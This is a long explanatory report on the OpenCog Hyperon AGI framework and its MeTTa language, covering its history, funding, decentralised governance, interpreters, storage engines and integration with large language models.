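# OpenCog Hyperon and the MeTTa language

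## What is Hyperon, and why was OpenCog rebuilt?

OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a machine that can learn and reason across domains at or above the human level. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, began designing it around 2020 with Alexey Potapov, Vitaly Bogdanov and other developers. It replaces most of an older framework, OpenCog, which Goertzel and his colleagues released in 2008 and which is now called OpenCog Classic.

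Hyperon is closer to a database with its own programming language than to a trained model like the ones behind chatbots. The database, called the Atomspace, stores knowledge alongside programs written in the language, MeTTa. Other programs can inspect and rewrite these stored programs. Researchers build learning and reasoning methods on top of this system. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, the project's own overview, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain that they work this way because they believe human-level intelligence has too many interdependent parts to come out of a simple design. They count large language models (neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next) among the simple designs.

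### Statements about statements

The Atomspace is a metagraph, which extends the ordinary graph of nodes joined in pairs by links. In an ordinary graph, a node for Tom and a node for "cat", joined by an "is a" link, record that Tom is a cat. In a metagraph, a link can also point to another link. To record that "Ann believes that Tom is a cat", a "believes" link runs from Ann to the "is a" link, because her belief concerns the whole statement. Another link can point to the "believes" link if somebody doubts that Ann holds this belief, and this nesting can continue without limit. A single link can also join more than two things, such as Ann, Tom, the fish and Monday in "Ann gave Tom a fish on Monday".

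OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links Atoms. An Atom can carry labels, such as a type or a statement's probability, so the store can record a high probability that Ann holds her belief and a low probability that the belief is true.

An ordinary graph database could store all this with an extra node to stand for the statement about Tom. Potapov recounts in Goertzel and colleagues that the team considered existing databases and decided against them. Search and indexing code would have needed to treat the extra nodes specially, and no existing query engine could handle variables in both the stored entries and the query.

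The project describes its approach as neural-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols, rules and logic. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (Goertzel, 2020) describes a system that Cisco built with SingularityNET, the organisation behind most of the Hyperon work. Several neural networks process images of a street, and an OpenCog rule combines their outputs to determine whether somebody is jaywalking. Because the definition of jaywalking is in a rule, a programmer can read and change it.

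### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel had been trying to build something of this kind for decades. His experiments with self-organising programs in the early 1990s produced nothing practical, and he wondered whether they were too small. In the late 1990s he tried a larger system, Webmind, made up of independent software agents spread over the internet, each looking for patterns. Goertzel wrote, with colleagues, that the technology of the time was not adequate for it.

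Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept its philosophy but changed the layout to one central store, the first Atomspace, and a set of processes that acted on it. This was partly because ordinary computers separate memory from processor, which suits a central store. Goertzel thought Webmind's design would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors. In 2008 the team open-sourced large parts of Novamente as OpenCog, and outside contributors began to add to it.

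Through all these rewrites, Goertzel maintained that general intelligence needs several kinds of reasoning and learning at once. In OpenCog these include Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draw conclusions from uncertain statements; MOSES, which evolves small programs and keeps the ones that work; a pattern miner, which searches the store for surprising regularities; and an attention system, which allocates processing time among Atoms.

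Goertzel argues for running them on one store because of "cognitive synergy". *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), a paper on joining PLN to neural-network software, defines this as cooperation between different inference methods that lets each overcome limits it would have alone. The idea draws on a view of the brain in which a problem that is hard to solve with one kind of memory is passed to another kind, which has its own way of learning.

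Nil Geisweiller's work on PLN shows how this could work in software. A logic engine searching for a proof faces an enormous number of possible next steps. If it records its past attempts in the Atomspace, the pattern miner can search those records for steps that tended to help, and the logic engine can try those first. This is only worthwhile if each method can read the other's intermediate results with little computation. Geisweiller's experiments ran extremely slowly, and Goertzel blamed the Atomspace.

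### What was wrong with the old system

Goertzel made that complaint on the project's mailing list in April 2021, while arguing with Linas Vepstas, the main developer of the existing Atomspace. Their exchange is the best record of the case for and against the rewrite. Goertzel (2021), in *AGI Discussion Forum*, said that because of memory and speed limits, the team's biology Atomspace held only a small share of the relevant biomedical knowledge. Hedra Seid, who was running PLN on it, had to restrict both the data she imported and the questions she asked, often to a few genes. A project on learning grammar had run into the same limits.

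Vepstas did not accept that the Atomspace was at fault. He had earlier made the biology team's own code 20 times faster by restructuring it, without touching the Atomspace, and then gained another 30 percent by adding a cache to the Atomspace. Nobody had reported the other problems to him. He suspected the cause was algorithms whose work grew explosively with the size of the problem. If so, a new data store would not fix them. Goertzel replied that neural networks had also looked like poor algorithms in the 1980s and 1990s, but later worked very well on better hardware with few changes.

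They also disagreed about whether the Atomspace was already "distributed". Vepstas said it was, because one Atomspace could send Atoms and queries to another over a network. Adrian Borucki, another participant, called that a *remote* store. He said that in a distributed store, a single query would run over pieces of the data on, say, a hundred machines and pool the answers. Vepstas thought he could write a basic version of this in an afternoon, but he then listed problems that would take much longer to solve, including crashed machines, uneven workloads and badly divided data. Goertzel thought the length of that list showed how far the existing code was from what he needed.

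Vepstas's speed-up of the biology code makes the team's diagnosis of its other slow programs less credible. But it does not address the memory complaint, because faster code does not let one machine hold a much larger body of knowledge. Vepstas asked for benchmarks and bug reports, and Goertzel replied that some of the problems were too obvious and too severe for that to make sense. So the developers went ahead with the rewrite on their own judgement, without a published test of how far the old system could scale.

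The case for rebuilding is stronger on program structure. OpenCog Classic relied on Vepstas's Pattern Matcher, which finds the parts of the Atomspace that fit a pattern with blanks in it. Over the years it also became able to run procedures and change the Atomspace during a search, until it was in effect a programming language inside a search routine. Goertzel complained that it had no built-in type system with an efficient checker, which would catch errors such as adding a number to a word, and that calls to neural-network toolkits were hard to combine with the matching.

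His proposal rested on a guess that an AGI system would spend the vast majority of its time on two small operations: checking whether a piece of the graph fits a pattern, and applying a rewrite rule to a piece of the graph. If the language broke programs into such steps, it could send some of them to other machines. It would not need to be good at sorting lists, because it could call other languages for that. Hyperon follows the same reasoning. Its pattern matcher mostly just matches patterns, and the program logic has moved out of it into MeTTa.

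OpenCog was meant to bring methods such as logic and neural networks together, but linking it to neural networks also caused problems. Potapov and Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a widely used deep-learning library. The combination worked, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks, especially when these ran on graphics chips. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* instead rebuilt PLN's rules inside PyTorch, the library's Python version, so that the training method for neural networks could also adjust the truth values in the logic. The paper's reason was that OpenCog's own machinery could be cumbersome and less efficient for this.

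OpenCog was also hard to use. Writing with colleagues, Goertzel concedes that the project had "pretty much failed" to gather a large community of developers. He attributes this to the difficulty of using the software, a lack of simple demonstrations, and the unpopularity of AGI at the time. Vepstas, who disagreed with him about most other things in 2021, also thought the shortage of users was the biggest problem, because nobody was finding out what needed fixing.

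### How the decision came about

The decision to rewrite OpenCog came gradually. In April 2020 Goertzel was writing about an "envisioned redesign" and a language with the working name Atomese 2. By March 2021 his *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) named Hyperon as the approach he was pursuing. A month later there was a prototype with entirely separate code, but he told the mailing list that the team had not decided how much of the old system to keep. Vepstas warned him that rewriting from scratch usually turns out to be a dire mistake, and that most of the exceptions are very expensive and years late.

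The language had its present name and a first specification by the end of that year. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes some members of the community building Hyperon while OpenCog Classic was still used for practical work. That work included part of the control software for Grace, an eldercare robot.

Vepstas continued to maintain the old Atomspace. In a message titled *Re: OpenCog.org website*, Vepstas (2023) proposed the brand "Classic" for the abandoned parts of OpenCog, which he said included the old PLN code, and a separate brand, "AtomSpace", for the store he maintained. OpenCog's GitHub page described that store as active, stable and supported as of 2024. A newcomer looking for OpenCog can therefore find either of two active code bases.

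### Who builds it, and who pays

Hyperon belongs to a group of related organisations, and Goertzel has a leading role in most of them. TWIML's undated biography *Ben Goertzel* describes him as leading both the OpenCog Foundation, the home of the open-source project, and the SingularityNET Foundation, which he started in 2017 to build a decentralised marketplace for AI services. In 2023 the project acknowledged that a small group at SingularityNET and the company TrueAGI had done most of the work on Hyperon, in a "somewhat insular manner".

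TrueAGI works to apply Hyperon to the needs of large companies. It and the hardware firm Simuli have also been designing a chip that would hold an Atomspace and match patterns in it directly. F1R3FLY, Greg Meredith's company, works on running MeTTa programs securely across decentralized networks.

SingularityNET is also part of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of blockchain-based AI projects. Ocean Protocol, a data-sharing project that helped found the alliance in 2024, left in October 2025. In a statement the following month, the alliance named SingularityNET, the software-agent developer Fetch.ai, and the computing network CUDOS as members. Goertzel was then also the alliance's chief executive.

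Hyperon's funding comes partly from commercial projects, in fields such as robotics and longevity research, and partly from crypto tokens. SingularityNET raised funds in 2017 by selling the public its own token, AGI, which was renamed AGIX in 2021. Developers publish AI services on its marketplace and receive AGIX when someone successfully uses them. The plan in 2023 was to offer Hyperon there as another service. People who lend the network their computers or data would also receive tokens. Tokens give the project funding that does not depend on a large technology company, but to the extent that SingularityNET relies on tokens it holds, its research budget rises and falls with their price.

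In spring 2026 Goertzel was recruiting for two more organisations, which he describes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. The OpenBGI Foundation would govern the open-source research, and OpenBGI Labs would make money from it through joint ventures ("BGI" stands for beneficial general intelligence). He was still looking for experienced managers and investors, and wrote that the organisation to deploy the technology at scale did not yet exist.

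### Keeping AGI out of one party's hands

Goertzel's interest in decentralised control is older than blockchains. In 1995 he put up a web page announcing a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform, and his early sketches for Webmind combined encryption with processing spread over many machines. He argues that whoever controls the first powerful AGI will have a great deal of power, and that a small group at the head of a company or a country is more likely to abuse it than a broad swath of humanity. He would therefore run AGI on machines with many different owners, under rules that the participants set together, with Linux and the internet as models.

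In his 2026 essay, he also argues that if a faction can capture an AGI infrastructure, one very probably will. His main example is OpenAI, where he thinks commercial pressure overwhelmed the founding nonprofit. He concludes that leaders' good intentions will not last, so protection has to come from governance that nobody can revoke. He thinks such governance is good for business too, because governments and regulated firms will hesitate to rely on a system that a single board vote could redirect.

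It is less clear that decentralised infrastructure would stop one party from controlling AGI. Goertzel and colleagues note that Hyperon runs well on an ordinary server farm without a blockchain. The code is open, so a government or company with enough hardware could run the most powerful copy in private. Open code prevents a monopoly on the design but does little to prevent one on computing power, which may matter more. Another concern is that Goertzel himself leads so many of the organisations involved, although he writes that nobody should trust any single party with AGI, "including my own sweet self".

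The most obvious objection is the risk of misuse. A company that runs a closed system can cut off a customer who is trying to build a weapon, but nobody can take back a system once anyone can download and run it. The planned network would charge tokens for computation, which would deter people from flooding it with requests but not from paying to do harm.

Goertzel grants that openness has risks but considers closed systems in a geopolitical arms race much more dangerous. He says a rational analysis shows this "pretty quickly", but the essay does not contain the analysis. The 2023 overview gives some of the beliefs behind his view: a pause is implausible because any country that stopped would fall behind, disaster is not especially likely, and early AGIs that work on healthcare, education and science will probably become compassionate.

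That last hope is about how an AGI would behave if left to itself, and it offers little protection against somebody who takes an open copy and changes its goals. The comparison with Linux has a similar gap. Criminals use Linux and the internet, and people have tolerated this because the damage has been bearable. Goertzel's case holds only if the damage from misused AGI would also be bearable, or if a closed monopoly would be even more dangerous.

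## How does MeTTa work, and how does Hyperon store and run it?

MeTTa, short for "Meta Type Talk", is a new language, although Goertzel once thought AGI researchers should resist the temptation to design languages. He came to that view after trying it himself in the mid-1990s. In a paper with colleagues, he recalls that researchers too often hoped a better language would make the real work easier, then found 30 years later that they had worked on the language for most of their careers.

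He thinks MeTTa is different because his team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it wanted to write. Potapov argues that a reasoning engine written in Python can keep its facts in the Atomspace, but its rules of inference are Python code, which the system cannot examine or rewrite as it can its facts. He wanted to store the rules there too.

He considered several existing languages too narrow. Prolog is for classical logic, Agda for checking proofs, and Church and Anglican for probabilistic models. Extensions such as ProbLog, which adds probabilities to Prolog, are separate projects that do not work together.

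### Atoms and queries

MeTTa has four kinds of atom. A symbol is a plain name, such as `Sophia`. A variable, such as `$x`, stands for something to be found. A grounded atom wraps data or code from outside MeTTa, such as a number or a Python function. An expression is a list of atoms in brackets, and it can contain other expressions. A program is a collection of expressions in an Atomspace:

```
(Sophia is a robot)
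(Tom is a cat)
(Sam is a frog)
```

The words "is" and "a" have no special meaning here. They are symbols, like `Sophia`. The interpreter stores each expression unless an exclamation mark tells it to evaluate the expression at once:

```
!(match &self ($x is a robot) (I know $x the robot))
```

`&self` refers to the Atomspace that holds the program. The first pattern describes what to look for, and the second what to return. Only the entry about Sophia matches the first pattern, so the result is `(I know Sophia the robot)`.

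Stored entries can also contain variables, a feature Potapov could not find in existing query engines. If the Atomspace holds the general rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, the query `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)` matches it when `$x` is `Socrates` and `$y` is `(Mortal Socrates)`. Unification is the process of finding values that make two expressions identical. A variable must have the same value everywhere it appears, so `($b likes $b)` matches `(Tom likes Tom)` but not `(Tom likes Sam)`.

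### Evaluation by equalities

An equality such as `(= A B)` tells the interpreter that it can replace `A` with `B`. It works in one direction only. The two equalities below define addition, with `Z` for zero and `S` for "the number after", so that `(S Z)` is one and `(S (S Z))` is two:

```
(= (add Z $y) $y)
(= (add (S $x) $y) (add $x (S $y)))
```

The second equality moves an `S` from the first number to the second, and the first equality applies when the first number has reached zero. To evaluate `(add (S Z) (S Z))`, or one plus one, the interpreter makes a chain of queries:

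1. It looks for an entry that fits `(= (add (S Z) (S Z)) $r)`. The second equality fits, with `$x` as `Z` and `$y` as `(S Z)`, so `$r` is `(add Z (S (S Z)))`.
2. It looks for an entry that fits `(= (add Z (S (S Z))) $r)`. The first equality fits, and `$r` is `(S (S Z))`.
3. It looks for an entry that fits `(= (S (S Z)) $r)` and finds none, so `(S (S Z))` is the answer.

Goertzel and colleagues capitalize one `add` in their printed version of this program. MeTTa would treat `Add` as a different symbol with no equality defined for it, so evaluation of the printed version would stop at `(Add Z (S (S Z)))` without reporting an error.

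A program can also search the equalities, since they are ordinary entries. The query `(= (add $x $y) Z)` searches for a rule that gives zero directly, and the match shows that both numbers must be `Z`.

Because variables can appear on both sides, the same rules can run backwards. Potapov's example defines green things as frogs, and frogs as things that croak and eat flies:

```
(= (green $x) (frog $x))
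(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eat_flies $x)))
(= (croaks Fritz) True)
(= (eat_flies Fritz) True)
```

Evaluating `(green Fritz)` gives `True`. A program can also evaluate `(green $x)` without naming anybody. The interpreter replaces this expression with `(frog $x)`, then with the two conditions. When it matches `(croaks $x)` against the stored entries, it finds the one for Fritz and sets `$x` to `Fritz`. The second condition also holds for Fritz, so `(if (green $x) $x (no-answer))` returns `Fritz`.

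Evaluating `(green Sam)` returns `(and (croaks Sam) (eat_flies Sam))`, because the Atomspace has no entry about whether Sam croaks. Prolog would normally return "false" here. MeTTa's result is more useful to a reasoning system, which can distinguish what is unknown from what is untrue and identify which facts would settle the question. But a programmer who expects true or false has to handle a third kind of result, and a spelling mistake produces the same kind of result as a missing fact.

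### Several answers, types and self-modification

A query or an evaluation can return more than one result. If the Atomspace lists Plato and Socrates as human, a search for humans returns both. For evaluation, *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* gives the example of a random bit defined with two equalities, `(= bin 0)` and `(= bin 1)`.

Types are optional. A programmer can declare `(: Z Nat)` to make `Z` a natural number, and `(: S (-> Nat Nat))` to make `S` a function from one natural number to another. A type can depend on a value. In one of Potapov's examples, the type of a list includes its length, so a list of two numbers has the type `(Vec Number (S (S Z)))`. A checker could use the length to catch a program that tries to read a third item. The declarations are entries in the Atomspace, so programmers can build their own type systems.

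Grounded atoms connect MeTTa to other languages. For example, evaluating the grounded atom `match` runs search code written outside MeTTa. Other grounded atoms add entries to an Atomspace or remove them. Since a program's rules are entries in its own Atomspace, the program can use these atoms to rewrite itself. If a running program removes `(= (croaks Fritz) True)`, `(green Fritz)` no longer evaluates to `True`.

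### What this flexibility costs

In Goertzel and colleagues, Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, lists several drawbacks, including that the code can be hard to read. MeTTa has no keyword that marks a function definition, and a program can rename almost anything, including the equals sign. Vandervorst starts with the definition `(= (succ $x) (S $x))` and renames its parts until it reads `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. The interpreter would treat both alike. He thinks the remedy is an editor that looks up and displays what each symbol does.

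Unification also takes a lot of computation, and many tasks do not need it. Programmers must remember that information can flow from results back to arguments, even in code meant to run one way. Nested queries add more computation. If a first search finds 10,000 messages and a second search looks for the reply to each, a simple interpreter runs the second search 10,000 times.

A symbol's special meaning can also clash with a developer's own use of it. One developer used a comma to mean a pair, and the code broke when the team later changed `match` so that a comma joined two queries. A program could warn about such clashes if it could read the definition of `match`, but it can't, because `match` is grounded rather than written in MeTTa.

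This last problem weakens Potapov's case for the language. Arithmetic and neural networks also enter MeTTa through grounded atoms, so MeTTa programs cannot inspect them any better than a Python library could. His argument holds only for the parts of a system that developers write in MeTTa, and if MeTTa is slow, they have a reason to write less in it.

### What the formal work establishes

MeTTa's first specification relied mostly on examples. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* (2021) outlines a more exact account, in which a program is a part of the metagraph that the interpreter reads as instructions for changing other parts. Goertzel left the full formalisation for later. The outline shows that self-modifying programs fit naturally into this account, but not that they can run fast. Goertzel called the efficient interpretation of MeTTa "an unexplored domain".

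*Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) gives rules for how a program runs. It describes a running program by four registers, ⟨i, k, w, o⟩, which hold the input, the knowledge base, a workspace and the output. Suppose the input holds a query *t*, and the knowledge base holds equalities (= t₁ u₁) to (= tₙ uₙ) whose left sides all unify with *t*. Each unification gives a set of values for the variables, σ₁ to σₙ. One step then removes *t* from the input and puts every result, u₁σ₁ to uₙσₙ, in the workspace, which is why a query can have multiple answers. Further steps rewrite the workspace in the same way, and a final rule moves results to the output. In the addition example, `(add Z (S (S Z)))` appears in the workspace, becomes `(S (S Z))` there, and moves to the output.

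The purpose is to let separate teams build versions of MeTTa that behave alike. This is needed because even the project's own papers differ on a basic point. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* defines an Atomspace as a set, so adding a fact twice has the same effect as adding it once. Meredith and colleagues use multisets, which keep both copies. A query for a fact added twice would return one answer under the first definition and two under the second.

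They also define a metered version for public networks. Each step has a price that depends on the values found and the results produced. Users pay from a balance they buy with tokens, and a step runs only if paying for it would leave the balance above zero. This stops anyone from tying up the network with an endless program.

Meredith and colleagues then translate MeTTa into the rho-calculus, a mathematical model of programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Their theorem is that two MeTTa states behave the same to an outside observer exactly when their translations do. They only sketch the proof, and their rules leave out types. So the paper gives implementers a standard for the untyped core of the language and a plausible argument that one way of running it is correct.

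### Faster interpreters

In 2020 Goertzel became convinced that two general operations on a metagraph, folding and unfolding, could approximate nearly all the algorithms in his approach. Folding combines the parts of a structure into a result, and unfolding builds a structure from a starting point. If the interpreter did both efficiently, logic, evolutionary learning and attention would all benefit.

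Hyperon's forum describes Hyperon Experimental, written in Rust, as the reference interpreter for experiments and prototypes. PeTTa, by Patrick Hammer, translates MeTTa into Prolog and runs it on SWI-Prolog, an established Prolog system. In *MeTTa language transpiler*, Hammer reports that PeTTa is on average at least 500 times faster than the Rust interpreter. He says the Rust interpreter is slower because it has a simple design, walks through the program's structure at run time, and lacks most optimisations.

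This is the clearest speed comparison between two versions of MeTTa, but Hammer, who reported it, wrote the faster one. He promised benchmarks that others could repeat, but his post does not list the programs he tested, and the average can depend heavily on which programs were chosen. His explanation is still plausible, because SWI-Prolog has had decades of work on the kind of search that MeTTa needs.

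PeTTa's *Smart dispatch*, a wiki page that Hammer edited in November 2025, explains part of why PeTTa is fast. An expression such as `(fib 33)` could be a function call or a list of two items. MeTTa's rules leave this open until the program runs, because an equality for `fib` might be added at any time. PeTTa settles most cases in advance. If a function called `fib` is already defined, PeTTa generates a direct call. Otherwise, it treats the expression as data.

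Hammer timed the alternatives on a deliberately inefficient program for the 33rd Fibonacci number. The program took 1.8 seconds with direct calls, 4.0 seconds when PeTTa checked at every call whether `fib` was a function, and 18 seconds when PeTTa translated each expression from scratch. The times differed less for a more efficient Fibonacci program, ranging from 1.5 to 3.8 seconds. These tests did not compare PeTTa with other systems.

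PeTTa decides whether an expression is a function call or data when it translates the code, which makes self-modification less convenient. If a program adds a new function while it runs, code translated earlier may still treat calls to that function as data. The programmer can retranslate the code or declare the function beforehand, and Hammer suggests that a later version could do this automatically. A system that constantly rewrote itself would gain less from PeTTa than the Fibonacci program does.

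Judging by PeTTa, the team could have built MeTTa on top of Prolog's existing engine from the start, though it may still have needed MeTTa's own notation and treatment of unknowns. Hammer argues that a logic language can easily host a functional one, while logic systems built inside functional languages have tended to be slow.

### MORK and the Distributed Atomspace

MORK, the MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel, is a new engine for storing and rewriting large Atomspaces in a computer's memory. It uses a prefix tree, in which entries that begin the same way share a path. `(Sam is a frog)` and `(Sam is a robot)` would share everything up to the last word. This saves space, and a search for facts about Sam can follow one branch and ignore the rest. A plain prefix tree helps less with a search for `($x is a robot)`, because the unknown comes first and the search has to try every branch.

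The tree comes from a software library called *pathmap*, which can also keep a single copy of a part that several trees share. When MORK combines or compares two large Atomspaces, it could therefore handle a shared part as a whole, without visiting every Atom in it.

MORK's README, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, sets a target of more than a billion Atoms on one high-end workstation. It estimates a "potential" speed-up of thousands to millions of times for important uses. A shorter version, *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, repeats the estimate, but neither gives a measured time. The longer README lists tests still to be done, such as keeping all cores of a 128-core machine busy and placing in the One Billion Row Challenge, a contest in processing a very large text file.

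*Tasks that once would have taken millions of years can become feasible* (2025), an article published by the crypto exchange MEXC, makes a still larger claim in its headline. It quotes Igor Malovytsia, a SingularityNET researcher, as saying that such tasks could take seconds. A better algorithm can achieve that kind of speedup on a well-chosen problem, because a bad algorithm can take almost any length of time. The claim is therefore poor evidence of how much faster an ordinary Hyperon program would run.

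Some of MORK's speed would come from restrictions. The community-written MORK wiki lists a limit of 64 each for the size of an expression, the size of a symbol and the number of times variables appear. The limit on variables pushes programmers to replace one large unification problem with many small ones, which partly addresses Vandervorst's worry about the computing resources needed. It would also require changes to some existing MeTTa code.

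MORK has its own control language, MM2, and its connection to ordinary MeTTa was still unsettled in late 2025. That November, the wiki's *Overview* page had the placeholder "{has some relationship to}" between "Hyperon" and "MeTTa". One planned link is MeTTa-IL, an intermediate language. Hyperon's forum describes it as a way to compile MeTTa programs into a form that can run on either MORK or a decentralised network. PeTTa offers another link, since its programs can use a MORK store if the user installs one, according to trueagi-io's *PeTTa*.

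The Distributed Atomspace (DAS), whose design was led by André Luiz de Senna, holds knowledge that does not fit on one machine. It uses two existing databases, Redis for the links between Atoms and MongoDB for the Atoms' properties, such as names. DAS sends a search for every link that points to a node to Redis, and a search for every node whose name fits a text pattern to MongoDB.

Databases usually cache recently used data to run faster, but Senna found that their usual assumptions about which data a program will need next don't fit Atomspaces well. His design therefore includes a local cache beside the MeTTa interpreter, with rules that choose what to keep based on patterns in the graph.

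By 2023 his team had tested a prototype with 300 million Atoms on five servers: three for Redis, one for MongoDB and one for DAS itself. Senna called the response times "encouraging" but gave no figures. The prototype was not yet connected to the MeTTa interpreter, and the test used simple AI algorithms. The test shows that the design can hold a large graph. Goertzel and Vepstas had disagreed about whether it is faster than the old Atomspace, and settling that would take the kind of benchmark Vepstas had asked for.

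### Running MeTTa on a blockchain

For decentralised networks, Meredith's company F1R3FLY has been developing a compiler that turns MeTTa into Rholang, a practical language based on the rho-calculus. Each of the four registers becomes a message channel, and independent parts of the program can run at the same time. MeTTaIL's *MeTTa Ecosystem* lists a F1R3FLY compiler called MeTTaTron among the current implementations.

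This would also make MeTTa a language for smart contracts, which are programs that the computers in a blockchain network jointly run and check. In 2023 the team planned to use it this way on the HyperCycle network. The ASI Alliance has since developed its own network, ASI:Chain, and released a developer version in November 2025 along with the first alpha version of Hyperon.

Meredith's 2023 speed figure for Rholang is about 1,000 transactions per second for each processor in a node, where a transaction is a single delivery of data from a sender to a receiver. One step of a MeTTa program takes several transactions. In the published translation, the program receives the query, collects each matching equality, sends out the results and puts the equalities back. MeTTa would therefore run at well under 1,000 steps per second on each processor. By comparison, Hammer's efficient Fibonacci program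 made 500,000 calls in 1.5 seconds on a single computer.

Meredith expects speed to grow as more nodes join. But in his design, the other nodes check each run and all nodes keep copies of the same state, so extra nodes would add more reliability than speed unless the network splits into groups that work on different things.

That may be acceptable for a contract that moves money, where a permanent and agreed record is worth waiting for, but it would be a poor way to run a reasoning engine that makes millions of small inferences. The 2023 plan partly allows for this, because a Hyperon agent would compile to Rholang only the scripts that deal with other agents and could run the rest on its own faster engine.

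## How does Hyperon use large language models, and does its case against them hold?

Work on Hyperon began before large language models dominated the AI industry, and the team did not design it as an answer to them. By 2023, though, anyone proposing another route to AGI had to explain why LLMs would not get there first. Goertzel and colleagues argued that LLMs can handle a huge range of tasks because their training data covers most of what people do from day to day. In their view, LLMs generalise only slightly beyond that data, and a general intelligence would have to go much further.

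The team thought this was why LLMs struggled with long chains of systematic reasoning, such as those behind scientific research and groundbreaking theorems, and why their creative work was often derivative. It therefore wanted to use LLMs as modules in a larger system. Potapov compared them to reflexes or instincts that explicit knowledge and reasoning would control. He thought that attaching a knowledge graph to an existing LLM through its prompts could bring quick results, but was probably not enough for human-level AGI. His alternative also had problems. Hyperon's graph would have to hold at least as much information as an LLM absorbs in training, and symbolic methods tend to be brittle because they often depend on handwritten rules.

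### LLMs and new mathematics

The claim about theorems no longer holds. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid.

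According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude's work, first in a simpler setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof's checkers are symbolic software. Earlier in the year, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel had already told Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about the dangers of AI, that LLMs do well in mathematics when a loop connects them to a formal verifier.

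But a proof checker only accepts or rejects steps. The ideas came from Alpöge and Claude, and a crucial idea in a problem that had been open for 167 years is hard to describe as a slight generalisation from training data.

Results from ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion. The test puts an AI agent into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning state from one request to the next.

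The 2023 overview may have described the LLMs of its day accurately, but it attributed their weakness to their dependence on training data. LLMs still depend on training data, so the weakness should have lasted if that explanation were right.

### Memory, learning and a stable self

The rest of the case is stronger. Developers train an LLM, then freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) before putting it to use. One reason for freezing them is catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned before when it trains on new material. Goertzel told Shapira that brains learn and act at the same time, and that he does not expect the freeze-and-use cycle to lead to AGI. The Riemann proof does not test this objection, because a model can help find a proof without retaining anything from the work.

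He also complained that LLMs have poor memory, both for past events and within a long task. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that he is right about how much memory matters, and that a fairly simple fix can help a lot, since the adapter carried over the model's own reasoning and did not need a knowledge graph. It is still unclear whether outside notes can fully replace learning in the weights. Goertzel considers them a commercially sensible workaround.

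His remaining complaint, that LLMs lack self-understanding, is harder to assess because he offers no measure of it.

Goertzel's current position is milder than the 2023 one. In his essay on OpenBGI, he grants that predicting the next token (a word or part of one) could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence, given unlimited resources. With realistic resources, he thinks the networks behind LLMs may be a key component but not the main architecture. He described the LLM to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that plugs into the system's main loop. The dispute is therefore largely about the resources LLMs would need, and every hard problem that an LLM-based system solves with existing resources counts against his position.

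He finds support in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. He told Shapira that it had about 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery" around the model. That is good evidence that a useful agent needs a lot of software besides its LLM, but much weaker evidence that this software should be a shared knowledge graph with its own language, as in Hyperon.

### Querying a neural network from MeTTa

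The simplest way to use an LLM in Hyperon is to wrap it in a grounded atom, which works like a function: a MeTTa program passes in text and gets text back. A more ambitious way is to wrap it in a Space, so that a program can query the model as if it were an Atomspace. Suppose a programmer has wrapped an LLM in a Space called `&llm`, and a program evaluates this:

```
!(match &llm (eats frog $x) (food $x))
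```

The query could then run as follows:

1. `match` passes the pattern `(eats frog $x)` to the Space.
2. The wrapper turns the pattern into a prompt, such as "List what frogs eat, one item per line".
3. The LLM returns the text "flies", "worms" and "slugs" on separate lines.
4. The wrapper turns each line into an atom, such as `(eats frog flies)`, and unifies it with the pattern to get a value for `$x`.
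5. `match` puts the values into the second pattern and returns `(food flies)`, `(food worms)` and `(food slugs)`.

A reasoning program could use these results without any special code for LLMs. But it would have to treat them more carefully than stored entries, because the same query might return a different list tomorrow and some items might be false. An LLM will often supply a plausible guess where an ordinary Atomspace would return nothing. A careful program would store each answer with a probability and a note of its source.

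Goertzel and colleagues also wanted queries to access a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. One Hyperon system could then contain several "neural lobes", each with a different kind of network, connected directly or through the Atomspace. A program can't access the activations of a commercial LLM that returns only text, so the team would need models it can run itself.

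The simple version has running code. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the public code for an agent described below, can call models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, or a model on the user's own machine. The 2023 overview proposed the neural Space that answers arbitrary patterns, but OmegaClaw does not need one.

### Weights inside the Atomspace

Goertzel's later white paper calls these wrappers "outside" integration, according to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*. Its "inside" integration would put the network in the Atomspace. A method called QuantiMORK would encode tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a network's weights, in the prefix trees that MORK uses for ordinary Atoms. MEXC describes the encoding as "multiresolution", which suggests that a program could read a rough version of an array first and the details only where needed.

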